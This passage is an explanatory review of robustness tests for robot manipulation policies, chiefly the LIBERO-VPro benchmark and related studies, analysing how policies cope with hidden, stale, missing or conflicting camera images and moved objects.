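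The harmful conditions seem to occupy a small part of the range. When Liu and colleagues spread their samples ten times as widely around the conditions they had found, π0.5's failure rate on LIBERO-Spatial fell from 98% to 18% for object orientation and from 75% to 17% for surface patterns, the same rates as under random sampling. But random orientations alone raised π0.5's average failure rate from 4% to 35%, so their conclusion that policies fail because of specific configurations and not general variation is too strong.

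The orientation results are also hard to interpret because objects could take any orientation, including lying on their side, which changed the correct grasp and may have made some tasks impossible. A search that rewards failure will favor any impossible tasks. Further training on conditions from the search cut π0.5's worst-case failure rate for orientation from 86% to 57%, which suggests that many of the tasks were possible, but the rest may not have been. Changing the lighting or surface patterns does not move the objects, so the nominal movement would still work, which makes the failures with surface patterns clearer evidence of a visual weakness.

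### When an object slips from the gripper

The *Eva-VLA* conditions stay fixed throughout a run, so they don't test whether a policy detects that something has gone wrong. *ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies false completion, in which a policy stops or moves on as if it had succeeded although the images show it hasn't. On a real robot, for example, π0 sometimes closed a drawer after failing to pick up the toy that belonged in it.

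They suspected that the policy was following proprioception and neglecting the cameras. To test this, they closed the gripper too early, near a cup, so that the proprioceptive reading suggested a grasp while the images showed a miss. π0 carried on to the goal in 46 of 50 trials and went back for the cup in four. When they replaced the proprioception with zeros, it carried on in 17 trials and went back in 33.

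The difference is far too large to be chance, so proprioception strongly influences this behaviour. It can't be the only cause, because the policy still carried on in a third of the trials without it. Removing it also doesn't solve the problem, since success in normal runs fell from 70% to 40%.

Li and colleagues built eight simulated tasks on LIBERO. In five of them, the simulator forces the gripper open after it has stayed closed for a set time, so the object falls. Two other tasks swap the butter and the cream cheese, and one moves both a bowl and its plate. The paper is inconsistent about whether the swap happens before the run or after the arm has started moving. The table shows average success rates in percent.

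| Policy | Dropped object | Swapped objects | Moved bowl and plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 13 | 0 | 12 |
| UniVLA | 18 | 8 | 20 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 25 | 6 | 18 |
| π0-FAST | 37 | 40 | 84 |
| π0 | 38 | 15 | 70 |
| π0.5 | 54 | – | – |
| ReViP | 62 | 37 | 84 |

ReViP adds a second vision-language model to π0. This model examines the third-person image and passes on cues about the state of the task, such as that the gripper no longer holds the cheese. ReViP recovered from drops much more often than π0, so the images contained information that π0 failed to use. π0.5 achieved over half of that improvement without the extra model.

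A drop physically removes the object from the gripper, so a policy that repeats its usual movement reaches the basket with nothing to put in it. Success is therefore good evidence that the policy noticed the loss and found the object again. Failure is harder to interpret, because the success rate doesn't distinguish a policy that carried on from one that went back but failed to grasp the object again. π0's success rate on LIBERO-Object is normally 98.8%, but it averages only 42% on the four drop tasks from that suite. The rate was 78% with cream cheese and 24% with butter, though both objects are small and fell in the same way. A policy that always ignored drops would have failed with both.

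The short recovery time may also explain some of the failures. Li and colleagues allowed 30 to 50 extra steps for recovery, or 1.5 to 2.5 seconds at LIBERO's usual rate. ReViP predicts 50 steps at once. If the robot executed all of them before receiving a new image, it could use up the extra steps before seeing the fallen object.

The drop also changes the proprioception because the fingers open, so these simulated failures alone can't show that a policy relied more on proprioception than on vision. The real-robot test with the cup is better evidence for that. Li and colleagues also dropped objects on the real robot, with ten trials per condition. π0's successes fell from eight to four when moving a cup and from seven to three when putting a toy in a drawer. ReViP's fell from ten to eight and from nine to seven on the same tasks.

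## How LIBERO-VPro alters what the robot sees during a run, September 2026

*LIBERO-VPro*, from September 2026, makes the camera images unreliable while the robot works. In contrast, when Li and colleagues made an object slip from the gripper in their ReViP tests, the cameras still showed the true scene. The LIBERO-VPro tests hide the target, black out or delay a camera, or make two cameras show conflicting images. Some also change the physical scene, for comparison.

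### How new the test is

The paper argues that earlier benchmarks changed the scene or the task but left the images coherent over time and consistent with each other. A table in the paper compares ten earlier benchmarks on LIBERO-VPro's twelve categories. None gets full credit in any category, and none gets even partial credit in five: masked contact regions, missing cameras, contradictory cameras, stale images, and policies that receive their own predicted images. The table favours LIBERO-VPro because it uses that benchmark's categories, so the individual entries are more informative than the overall pattern.

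At least one entry in the table is too harsh. Fei and colleagues get no credit for testing missing cameras, although they replaced the third-person view with black frames for three policies. The table may leave this out because it was a follow-up experiment outside their fixed benchmark. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested policies on LIBERO with noise, dead pixels, motion blur, colour changes, and rotated or shifted images. It gets partial credit for testing corrupted images, which seems fair because the images were degraded but still arrived on time.

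The table also omits two relevant benchmarks that predate September 2026. The ReViP tests had already changed the scene during a run. *LIBERO-Occ*, by a different group (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), hid the target object, its destination or both behind other objects in June 2026.

Elsewhere the paper claims more narrowly that earlier tests had no image corruption timed to stages of the task, no conflicting camera views and no policy running on its own predictions. This is true of all the benchmarks above. None of them delayed or froze a single camera either.

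In the same month, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced MAIL-Bench in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*. They claimed to be the only ones testing the lasting loss of a camera partway through a run. MAIL-Bench uses simulated kitchens instead of LIBERO's tabletops. It cuts off the wrist camera, the third-person cameras or all of them after 30%, 45% or 60% of the policy's usual completion time.

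LIBERO-VPro contains both static shifts and runtime interventions, which *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) separates. In a static shift, the tester sets the rule before the run and never changes it, while a runtime intervention depends on what has happened in the run so far. A constant camera delay is therefore static, even though it affects every image. A blackout that starts when the robot reaches for the bowl is a runtime intervention.

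Its twelve categories fall into four groups, which the paper calls dimensions:

| Dimension | Categories | Real problem | Ability under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual evidence degradation | Masked target object, masked receptacle, masked interaction region, temporary corruption, missing camera | Clutter or the arm blocks the view, or a camera fails | Acting on incomplete images |
| Camera staleness | Delayed, frozen or replayed images | Slow cameras, dropped frames, poor synchronisation | Acting on the current state despite old images |
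| Visual source consistency | Contradictory cameras, predicted images in place of real ones | One view is wrong, or a prediction drifts from reality | Reconciling conflicting evidence |
| Task-relevant scene variation | Distractors, changed preconditions, ambiguous states, deformed objects | The workspace differs from the one in training | Adapting the movement to the scene |

### Hiding part of the view

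In one LIBERO-Spatial task, the robot must pick up a black bowl between a plate and a ramekin and put it on the plate. The bowl is the target object and the plate is the target receptacle. LIBERO-VPro masks 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of either one in the images. Four schedules control when the mask is present, and some add or remove it around the time of the grasp or placement. For example, a schedule can mask the bowl only until the robot grasps it, or only afterwards.

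*LIBERO-Occ* uses real obstructions in the simulated scene instead. Its program places an extra object on the line between the third-person camera and the target, then measures how much of the target has disappeared from view:

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{visible}}}{A_{\text{full}}},$$

where $A$ is the target's area in the image. A physical object blocks the view in a more realistic way, but it can also block the arm. Li and colleagues therefore replay the original demonstration in each altered scene and keep the scene only if the task still succeeds. This proves that one path remains clear, though a policy that takes a slightly different path may still hit the obstruction. They also reject scenes in which the target is almost invisible. An image mask can cover 100% of the bowl without making the task physically harder, so a failure must come from the changed image.

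Interaction-cue masking covers a smaller region and leaves the rest of the scene visible. It hides the gripper, the area where the gripper touches the object, or the area where the object touches its destination. The policy still receives the gripper's position through proprioception, but that can't show whether the bowl's rim is between the fingers. This category tests whether the policy needs to see such details.

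Temporary corruption blacks out whole images or fills them with noise. The researchers vary how often this happens and during which phase of the task, from the approach to just before placement. Varying the phase shows when a policy relies most on its cameras. In the study, corruption did more harm while the arm was reaching for the object, carrying it or preparing to place it than during the grasp.

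Action chunks complicate such tests because corruption that falls between a policy's camera readings doesn't affect it. Two policies tested on the same schedule can therefore receive different amounts of corruption unless the tester times it to their readings. When Jiang and colleagues cut off a camera, they avoid this problem by discarding the rest of the current chunk and making the policy choose new actions immediately, so the loss affects every policy as soon as it begins.

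The last category in this dimension removes either the third-person or the wrist camera. The policy then receives only the remaining view, a constant image in place of the missing one, or a second copy of the remaining view. A constant image is obviously not a view of the table, while a copy looks valid but comes from the wrong position. Jiang and colleagues supply no substitute and mark the camera as unavailable. Unlike a constant or duplicated image, this mark indicates that the view is missing, provided the policy can interpret it.

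### Old images from one camera

A stale image was accurate when the camera took it but no longer matches the scene. LIBERO-VPro produces stale images with three fixed delays, a freeze and a replay of earlier images. It applies each of these five methods to one camera at a time while the other stays current, which makes ten settings. With a fixed delay of $d$ steps, the policy at step $t$ receives the image from step $t-d$. With a freeze at step $t_0$, the policy keeps receiving the image from $t_0$, which is $t-t_0$ steps old at step $t$.

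Suppose the third-person camera freezes just before the hand closes around the bowl. As the arm carries the bowl towards the plate, the camera's image still shows the bowl on the table with the hand beside it. The wrist camera shows the bowl between the fingers, and proprioceptive readings show that the hand has risen. A policy that relies on the wrist camera and proprioception can finish the task, but one that relies on the frozen image may keep trying to grasp a bowl it already holds.

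Every real robot has some delay. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports about 30 milliseconds for an image to reach the computer from the camera, and about 40 milliseconds before the policy's action is ready. This is less than one 50-millisecond LIBERO step. Even so, that robot's movements became jittery and its performance got much worse when the researchers raised the policy's computing time to 60 milliseconds. Delays grow when the policy runs on a remote computer. *Speculative Policy Orchestration* (2026) considers network delays of 30 to 100 milliseconds, and notes that sending whole action chunks keeps the robot moving but makes it act for longer on an old view.

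The harm from a delay depends on how much the scene changes during it, so its length in milliseconds is only a rough measure of severity. In *Alpha* (2026), all 15 attempts to pick up a block succeeded with information half a second old. The block moved only 2.5 cm in that time, and the gripper opened to 8 cm. In *WasserMan* (2026), by contrast, two policies had to turn a valve and open a hatch in a simulated underwater setting. Neither policy completed either task when the wrist camera showed its first image for the whole run, even though readings of the robot's own state stayed current.

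Making only one camera's image stale shows which camera a policy depends on, but a failure could come either from the image being out of date or from its mismatch with the other camera's current image. Delaying all the inputs together would remove the mismatch. *Homeward* (2026) ran such a test in November, with both images and the joint readings five steps old. Without the paper's own correction method, every policy got worse, by 15 to 48 percentage points. Old inputs can therefore cause failures even when they match each other, though the delayed joint readings may account for part of that loss.

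### Cameras that disagree

In a cross-view contradiction, both images are current but one is false. The researchers alter one camera's image so that it disagrees with the other about one of four things:

- **Quantity:** how many objects there are.
- **Existence:** whether an object is there at all.
- **Position:** where the object is.
- **State:** the object's condition, such as whether a drawer is open.

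In the bowl task, a position contradiction could make the third-person camera show the bowl on the far side of the plate while the wrist camera's view stays accurate. If the policy follows the false image, the wrist camera will show bare table when the hand arrives. A policy that can combine the two views should then search elsewhere.

Existence contradictions are the most realistic of the four, because one camera often can't see an object that another can. Position contradictions are less realistic, because a camera seldom shows a bowl where there isn't one, so they are more useful for testing which image the policy follows than for simulating a common fault. The paper notes that a policy can succeed without resolving a contradiction. For instance, when an extra bowl appears in one image, the real target is still visible in its usual place in both.

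The other category in this dimension applies only to WAMs that generate images of the future. The policy receives one real observation at the start. From then on, its own predicted images replace the camera images:

$$o_0 \rightarrow \hat o_1 \rightarrow \hat o_2 \rightarrow \cdots$$

Of the six policies in the study, only LingBot-VA can run this way. If the real bowl slips while the predicted images show a firm grasp, the policy cannot see the slip and will probably continue to the plate. The test measures how long the predictions stay accurate enough to control the arm. Small prediction errors can compound, much as action errors do, because each predicted image is used to predict the next.

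### Changing the scene itself

The fourth dimension changes the scene, as LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus did. The cameras work normally, but the policy has to respond to something new. Four types of distractor share the target's category, colour, shape or affordance (what a person or robot can do with it). A fifth takes the target's usual place, and a sixth obstructs the arm's usual path.

For the bowl task, the fifth type moves the bowl nearby and puts a different object between the plate and the ramekin. Both cameras show the change correctly. A policy that looks for the bowl can still find it, but one that reaches for the bowl's usual place will touch the wrong object.

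When a precondition changes, the old sequence of actions is no longer enough. The instruction stays the same, but the receptacle may be closed, so that the robot has to open it before putting anything inside, or the object may start in an unusual pose, such as upside down. Failure here isn't necessarily visual, since a policy may recognise that a drawer is closed but never have learned to open it and then continue with the original task. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar failure when they combined two familiar tasks in one instruction.

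Visual state ambiguity uses the same two attributes, openness and pose, but doesn't change the physical object. Instead, the images show several states at once, such as a bowl that appears both upright and inverted. This category doesn't fit the paper's description of the dimension, in which the scene changes while the observations stay complete and consistent. It is included for comparison with the changed preconditions.

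The last category deforms the target object in four ways, called taper, multipeak, twist and asymmetric, each at three severity levels. It remains the same kind of object, but the robot may need to grasp it at a different place or angle.

### Which successes are ambiguous

The paper marks five categories as diagnostic: the three kinds of masking, contradictory cameras and ambiguous states. In all five, the real target stays where it was, so a policy that follows its spatial prior can succeed without finding the target in the images.

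The distractor in the target's usual place helps distinguish such a policy from a robust one. The table shows what three simplified policies would do, assuming each can perform the necessary grasp.

| How the policy locates the bowl | Bowl fully masked | Bowl moved, another object in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Always reaches for the usual place | Succeeds | Fails |
| Only looks for the bowl itself | Fails | Succeeds |
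| Looks for the bowl, and uses the usual place if it can't see it | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The first and third policies succeed equally often with the mask, but only the third is robust. The second has good visual grounding but no fallback when the images are masked. A policy that scores low under masking can therefore be using the images better than one that scores high.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the second condition both adds a distractor and moves the bowl. The policy may fail because it goes to the distractor, or because it recognises the bowl but can't reach the new position accurately. To distinguish these causes, the researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the bowl, the distractor, both or neither. Touching only the distractor is good evidence that the policy went to the wrong place, while touching the bowl but failing the task suggests a problem with the movement.

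If the mask stands out from the table, it may also reveal the bowl's position. A policy could then use the mask to locate the bowl without seeing any of it. A test that both masked and moved the bowl would show whether the policy follows the mask or returns to the bowl's usual place.

Ambiguous states need a separate comparison. If a policy succeeds when a bowl merely looks as if it might be inverted but fails when the bowl really is inverted, uncertainty in the image can't explain the whole failure. Either the policy has trouble with the movement that an inverted bowl requires, or it didn't detect the change. Comparisons should treat openness and pose separately because the two category averages mix them in different proportions. The published averages imply that openness accounts for about 16% of the ambiguity trials but over 40% of the precondition trials.

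The paper treats stale and missing camera images as ordinary robustness tests, where a higher score is better. A policy that never uses the wrist camera would score very well when that camera fails, and Jiang and colleagues count this as robustness. That is reasonable for judging whether the robot will keep working after a camera fails. But a high score doesn't show that the policy uses its cameras well, and a policy that ignores its wrist camera may be worse at tasks that need a close view.

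*LIBERO-VPro* warns that a higher score is not always better, but its overall score is the plain average of all eleven categories, including the five diagnostic ones. A policy can therefore raise its overall score by ignoring the images in those five. The six ordinary categories are a better basis for ranking policies, and the diagnostic results can help explain the scores.

### Scale and limits

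The twelve categories contain 96 experimental settings, such as one mask size with one schedule. Applying these to LIBERO's 40 tasks gives 3,296 task-condition cases instead of 3,840, because some settings don't suit every task. For example, a tester can't close a plate. The study ran ten trials per case with three VLA policies (OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5) and three WAMs (FastWAM, LingBot-VA and LaWAM).

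Six policies in every case would make 197,760 episodes, but the paper reports about 196,000. The test with predicted images accounts for the difference. It should involve 40 cases, or 400 episodes, and five of the policies can't take part:

$$3{,}296\times10\times6-5\times400=195{,}760.$$

With only ten trials, the standard error for a single case can reach 16 percentage points. A setting that covers all 40 tasks has 400 trials per policy, so its standard error is at most 2.5 points if the trials are independent. The results are therefore much better for comparing types of fault than for determining which individual tasks a policy can do.

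Averaging over a category can also obscure its hardest setting. A policy that succeeds in 97% of trials with each of the three smaller masks and 77% with the full mask averages 92%. A reader who sees only that average might conclude that hiding the bowl hardly matters, although the policy's success rate drops 20 points when the bowl is completely hidden.

All six policies learned from the standard LIBERO demonstrations, in which both cameras always work and objects stay near their usual places. The researchers used released versions where possible but had to train LingBot-VA themselves on three of the four suites. As with LIBERO-Plus, failures may come partly from the narrow demonstrations, and the same policy might learn to cope with a missing camera if its training data included such cases.

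The main measure is also binary. A policy that opens a closed drawer and then drops the bowl scores zero, the same as one that pushes the bowl against the closed drawer. The contact records add detail for some of the distractor tests, but most categories have only the success rate.

LIBERO-VPro mostly tests one fault at a time. Real faults can coincide, such as when the arm blocks the view of a camera that is also delayed. Fei and colleagues found that pairs of changes usually did more harm than their separate effects predicted. Their pairs didn't include stale or contradictory images, so it is unclear whether combinations involving those faults would do the same.

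## What six policies did under LIBERO-VPro

The six policies usually completed a task when the target object was hidden from the cameras, and usually failed when it was visible but not in its usual place. The table shows their success rates in percent in each *LIBERO-VPro* category. FastWAM, LingBot-VA and LaWAM are the world-action models. Asterisks mark the diagnostic categories.

| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA | LaWAM |
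|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 97.0 | 92.5 | 97.2 | 98.8 | 97.0 | 98.5 |
| Masked target object* | 91.3 | 81.0 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 84.7 | 93.4 |
| Masked receptacle* | 54.3 | 87.5 | 95.7 | 95.1 | 96.8 | 91.1 |
| Masked interaction cues* | 16.2 | 71.6 | 47.5 | 69.4 | 70.4 | 69.1 |
| Contradictory cameras* | 54.5 | 51.5 | 59.2 | 63.6 | 70.1 | 58.4 |
| Ambiguous states* | 88.2 | 70.7 | 85.8 | 94.7 | 93.3 | 91.3 |
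| Temporary corruption | 76.4 | 70.9 | 82.8 | 81.3 | 67.9 | 86.0 |
| Missing camera | 29.3 | 28.2 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 21.0 | 18.0 |
| Stale camera | 24.0 | 27.0 | 20.5 | 17.0 | 34.5 | 16.6 |
| Distractors | 65.1 | 61.3 | 70.9 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 69.5 |
| Changed preconditions | 39.4 | 37.1 | 45.5 | 43.6 | 45.5 | 41.4 |
| Deformed target | 81.7 | 79.3 | 85.4 | 88.2 | 86.4 | 87.8 |

### Masked objects and masked grippers

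With the target object masked, success stayed between 81% and 93%. Masking the receptacle did little harm to five of the policies but cut OpenVLA-OFT's success to 54%. This drop may not be a weakness, because a policy that locates the plate visually before releasing the bowl needs the plate to be visible. Moving the plate would show whether OpenVLA-OFT does this, but the distractor tests move only the target object.

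These averages cover 16 combinations of mask size and schedule, so they can hide a serious failure. π0.5 lost 3.79 points on average. If a single combination caused the whole loss, the policy's success rate there would have been

$$97.2-16\times3.79\approx 36.6\%.$$

*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran a stricter test and got a very different result. It tested π0.5 and GR00T, another VLA policy, on LIBERO-Spatial. For the whole rollout, it removed the objects from one camera's images, so that camera showed an empty table while the real objects stayed in place. With the objects removed from the third-person view, success rates were 36% to 83%, depending on the policy and on whether it received proprioception. With the objects removed from the wrist view, success rates were at most 3%, so these policies couldn't finish a task on memory alone.

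Many of LIBERO-VPro's masks cover only part of the object or disappear during the run, and a visible mask may still mark where the object is. The results therefore show that policies tolerate partial or temporary loss of the target's appearance, but not that they don't need to see it.

LIBERO also seems to require little visual detail. In *See What Matters*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained π0 to use four image vectors instead of the usual 256. This version averaged 95.5% success on LIBERO, compared with 94.4% for the normal version. Each vector contains some information about the rest of the image, so using only four is not the same as covering 98% of the image.

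Masking the interaction cues was much more harmful. Success fell to 16% for OpenVLA-OFT, 48% for π0.5 and about 70% for the other four. For all six policies, masking the gripper did more harm than masking any other region in this category. *LIBERO-VPro* concludes that policies depend strongly on visual feedback from where the gripper meets the object.

Another possible reason is that a policy uses the image of the gripper to locate its own hand. When Suh and colleagues hid only the fingers from the wrist camera, policies without proprioception dropped to 25% (π0.5) and 13% (GR00T), while those with it reached 59% and 88%. Proprioception gives the position of the hand and fingers but no information about the object, so much of the loss must have come from missing information about the robot.

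A lack of proprioception may also explain why π0.5 lost more than π0. The released LIBERO version of π0.5 doesn't use proprioception, and the LIBERO-VPro study used released versions where it could. But this can't explain OpenVLA-OFT's result, because OpenVLA-OFT receives proprioception and still had the largest loss.

### One faulty camera at a time

The next table shows success rates in percent when one camera's images were stale or missing and the other worked normally.

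| Policy | Third-person stale | Wrist stale | Third-person missing | Wrist missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 37 | 11 | 43 | 15 |
| π0 | 33 | 21 | 49 | 8 |
| π0.5 | 21 | 20 | 43 | 2 |
| FastWAM | 22 | 12 | 20 | 1 |
| LingBot-VA | 56 | 13 | 41 | 1 |
| LaWAM | 10 | 23 | 1 | 35 |

Five of the six policies depend more on the wrist camera than on the third-person camera. For π0.5, this shows only when a camera is missing, because its two results for stale images are too close to tell apart. LaWAM depends more on the third-person camera, succeeding in 35% of rollouts without the wrist camera and 1% without the third-person camera.

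The three VLA policies did worse with an old third-person image than with none. π0.5 succeeded in 43% of rollouts when that image was missing and 21% when it was stale. Suh and colleagues found a larger difference in the same direction. Across three LIBERO suites, their π0.5 succeeded in 28.9% of rollouts with a black third-person image and 5.8% with a frozen one, and GR00T in 51.6% and 9.3%. Unlike a black image, a frozen one gives a false position for the arm and anything it is carrying.

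Temporary blackouts and noise were less harmful, with success rates of 68% to 86%. They did little damage during the grasp, perhaps partly because a grasp is short. OpenVLA-OFT was more sensitive to corruption early in the task, and π0 and LaWAM to corruption after the grasp.

The camera that matters most can also change during a task. On LIBERO-Spatial, π0.5 failed every rollout when Suh and colleagues froze its wrist camera from the start, but succeeded in 69% when they froze that camera after the gripper had closed. When they instead froze the third-person camera after the gripper had closed, the policy succeeded in only 7%. This version of π0.5 therefore needed current wrist images to pick up the bowl and current third-person images to carry it to the plate.

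Success rates varied with the type of conflict between the two camera views. π0.5 succeeded in 79% of rollouts when the views conflicted on the number of objects, 74% when they conflicted on an object's state, 57% when they conflicted on whether an object existed, and 53% when they conflicted on where it was. LingBot-VA had the highest success rate in all four tests, including 66% for conflicting positions.

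A policy could get a position score near 50% without comparing the two camera views. If the test falsifies each camera equally often, a policy that always relies on the wrist camera would succeed when the third-person image is false and fail when the wrist image is false, scoring about 50% overall. Separate results for each falsified camera would show whether a policy relies on one camera or compares both views and sometimes chooses wrongly.

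### Lookalikes and the usual place

Adding a distractor that shared the target's category, colour, shape or affordance lowered most policies' scores by 5 to 8 points on average. Excluding π0, the largest single drop was 17 points, for OpenVLA-OFT when the distractor was of the same category as the target. The policies could therefore usually tell the target from a similar object.

Most rollouts failed when a different object took the target's usual place and the target was moved nearby. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 4%, FastWAM in 5%, LingBot-VA in 8% and LaWAM in 15%. π0.5 was the best of the six at 22%, close to the 21% it reached when Zhou and colleagues moved objects in LIBERO-PRO. The study's few physical rollouts with this distractor had similar results. The category average obscures these failures, with π0.5 scoring 71%, because four of the six distractors are harmless lookalikes.

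The gripper-contact records support the spatial prior as the explanation. The gripper touched only the distractor in a substantially larger share of rollouts when an object was in the target's usual place. Difficulty recognising the target is an unlikely cause, because the gripper went to the target more often when the distractors shared its colour or shape. Some distractor-only contacts could still be accidents, because the target is close by and the gripper may knock the distractor on its way there.

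The contact records also can't show whether a policy goes to the usual place regardless of what is there or because it sees something to grasp. In Zhou and colleagues' empty-table examples, the arm made nearly the same movement with no target present, which favours the first explanation.

But the policies don't ignore small changes in position. Suh and colleagues shifted the target by 3 cm in one camera's image or in both, and recorded the movement that the policy chose without executing it. Let $u_0$ be the movement when both images show the original position, $u_1$ the movement when both show the shifted one, and $u_c$ the movement when only camera $c$ shows the shift. The influence of camera $c$ is

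$$P_c=\frac{(u_c-u_0)\cdot(u_1-u_0)}{\lVert u_1-u_0\rVert^2}.$$

A value of 0 means that changing this camera's image alone has no effect in the relevant direction, and 1 means it has the full effect. When π0.5's hand was within 6 cm of the target, the median was 0.87 for the wrist camera and 0.03 for the third-person camera. At 24 to 40 cm, it was 0.61 for the wrist camera and 0.38 for the third-person camera. GR00T's value for the wrist camera was close to 0.9 at every distance. These figures come from the half of the observations in which the shift changed the movement most, so they describe which camera the policy follows when position affects its movement.

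A 3 cm shift is within the range of LIBERO's own starting positions. The results would make sense if the policies learned to head for the usual area and correct for small differences within it, mainly using the wrist camera, but did not learn to correct for targets outside it.

An obstacle in the arm's usual path was the second-hardest distractor, with success rates of 25% to 48%. These failures are weaker evidence of a visual problem, because a policy may detect the obstacle but not have learned how to move around it.

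### Changed scenes and ambiguous images

Visual ambiguity did much less harm than a real change in the same attribute. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates (%) among the six policies.

| Attribute | Real change | Ambiguous image |
|---|---|---|
| Receptacle open or closed | 52–68 | 81–100 |
| Object's pose | 25–30 | 69–94 |

FastWAM succeeded in every rollout when the images left it unclear whether a receptacle was open, but in 60% of rollouts when the receptacle's state had actually changed.

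*LIBERO-VPro* concludes that the policies mainly have difficulty adapting the movement, not interpreting an uncertain image. The comparison rules out uncertainty as the main cause, but the policies may also have overlooked the change.

The difference between the two attributes may come from the demonstrations. LIBERO includes tasks in which the robot opens a drawer, so the policies' training covered that movement, although not always in the task being tested. Objects in the demonstrations normally start in one orientation, so the policies had little chance to learn the grasp that an upside-down bowl needs.

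The policies did better with deformed targets, scoring 70% to 92% on the four deformations. Twisting was the hardest for all six. A deformed bowl is still in the usual place and often allows roughly the usual grasp, so these scores are weak evidence of whether a policy used detailed information about the bowl's shape.

### LingBot-VA on its own predictions

LingBot-VA completed 97.0% of the tasks with camera images and 53.8% when its own predicted images replaced them. Success fell from 98% to 22% on LIBERO-Long, from 98% to 52% on Object, from 95% to 60% on Spatial and from 97% to 81% on Goal. With 100 rollouts per suite, the standard errors are at most 5 percentage points.

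The paper attributes the losses to accumulating prediction errors, and the collapse on the longest tasks fits this. But duration doesn't fully explain the results, because LingBot-VA did best on Goal tasks, which normally have a higher step limit than Spatial or Object tasks. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, which may make the images easier to predict.

The 53.8% also doesn't measure how accurate the predictions were. Nothing unexpected happened in the real scene, so a policy that predicted a typical run and made the typical movements could succeed.

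Good predictions don't guarantee good actions either. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) tested a world-action model that uses only a third-person camera. As the researchers moved the camera further around the scene, success fell from 53% to 3%, but the quality of the predicted images stayed roughly constant after adjusting for the new viewpoint. The failure must have arisen when the model converted the predicted scene into movement. LingBot-VA's camera hadn't moved, so the same problem may not affect it here.

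### What the overall average measures

All three world-action models scored higher than all three VLA policies on the paper's overall score, which is the unweighted average of all eleven categories. The next table shows results, in percent, for the diagnostic and ordinary categories separately.

| Policy | All eleven | Five diagnostic | Six ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 60.9 | 52.6 |
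| π0 | 60.6 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| π0.5 | 64.5 | 76.3 | 54.6 |
| **VLA average** | **60.5** | **69.9** | **52.6** |
| FastWAM | 66.0 | 83.2 | 51.6 |
| LingBot-VA | 67.3 | 83.1 | 54.2 |
| LaWAM | 65.7 | 80.7 | 53.2 |
| **WAM average** | **66.3** | **82.3** | **53.0** |

The world-action models lead by 5.8 points across all eleven categories but by only 0.4 points across the six ordinary ones. Almost the whole lead therefore comes from the other five, where a higher score isn't clearly better. When only the six ordinary categories are counted, π0.5 moves from fourth place to first, and OpenVLA-OFT moves from last to fourth, ahead of FastWAM.

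The remaining 0.4-point gap is much smaller than the differences within each group, and it depends on the choice of measure. The world-action models started from a higher nominal average than the VLA policies (98.1% against 95.6%), so they kept a slightly smaller share of their nominal success in the ordinary categories (54% against 55%).

The diagnostic scores also don't show that the world-action models make better use of the images. If the models did, they should have done well when the target moved and another object took its place, but π0.5 beat all three in that test.

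*LIBERO-VPro* describes visual robustness as "architecture-dependent". The missing-camera results give this some support, since all three VLA policies did better than all three world-action models, though π0.5 (22.7%) only narrowly beat LingBot-VA (21.0%). Other results vary more within a group than between groups. With a stale camera, two world-action models, LingBot-VA and LaWAM, had the highest and lowest scores of all six policies. These two models also depend on opposite cameras.

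Comparing six finished policies can't isolate the effect of architecture, because they also differ in size, pretraining and other details. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) ran six models on LIBERO-Plus. Its most robust model, OpenPI, had an average success rate of 85.3% across six kinds of change, and the world-action model Cosmos Policy had 80.5%. The paper does not attribute such differences to architecture, for the same reason.

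*What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) provides a more informative, controlled comparison. It compared four ways of adding future prediction to a policy with a baseline that learned only from actions. All four improved average success on both LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, and learning to predict the future helped more than the extra network capacity and inputs did by themselves. This is evidence that learning to predict can improve robustness to changes such as those in LIBERO-Plus. The LIBERO-VPro averages don't show whether it also helps with stale, missing or contradictory images.

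### Whether unfamiliar inputs explain the failures

The standard LIBERO demonstrations contain no black frames and no frozen images paired with a moving wrist view. A network's output on such inputs is largely arbitrary because training did not constrain it. A policy with visual grounding may therefore still fail because it was not trained on these faults. The same objection applies to the black-frame test by Fei and colleagues.

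Suh and colleagues retrained π0.5 with the third-person image blacked out in 20% of the training samples. On LIBERO-Spatial, its success rate with that image black rose from 22% to 94%, about the same as with normal images. The remaining inputs therefore contained enough information, and the original policy failed because it hadn't learned to use them alone. The same training raised the success rate with a frozen third-person image from 2.7% to 53%, even though the training data contained no frozen images.

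Without retraining the network, they also tried replacing its internal vectors for the black image with the average of its vectors for normal training images. This added no information about the current scene, yet success rose from 22.7% to 64.7%. The average contains a rough picture of the usual layout, so some of the improvement may come from strengthening the spatial prior. The rest must come from giving the network an input closer to those it was trained on.

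The results are less uniform for the wrist camera. Replacing the vectors made no difference to π0.5 when that camera was black from the start, but retraining with black wrist images raised π0.5 from 21% to 73% and GR00T from 8% to 93%. Much of the apparent need for the wrist camera therefore also comes from training, at least on LIBERO-Spatial, where objects stay near their usual places.

LingBot-VA's results also support the objection. It completed only 1% of tasks without a wrist camera, although it still received real third-person images throughout. It completed 54% when it ran on its own predicted images and received no real ones after the first observation. Lack of current information therefore can't be the main reason for the 1%. A more likely reason is that the inputs in the missing-camera test don't resemble normal camera images, while the predicted images do.

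A fairer missing-camera test would exclude the unfamiliar image. Jiang and colleagues do this by giving the missing camera's vectors zero weight in attention, the step where the network combines information from its inputs, so the pixels in that camera's slot don't affect the actions. The policy still needs training with cameras absent, so that the test isn't the first time it runs without one.

Frozen and delayed images are normal individually, but their combination with the other inputs is new. When Suh and colleagues replaced the vectors of a frozen third-person image with the average, π0.5's success rose from 6% to 68%. The policy did better without the old image than with it, so it must have been using that image. Failure with a frozen camera is thus evidence that a policy relies on that camera rather than ignoring the images.

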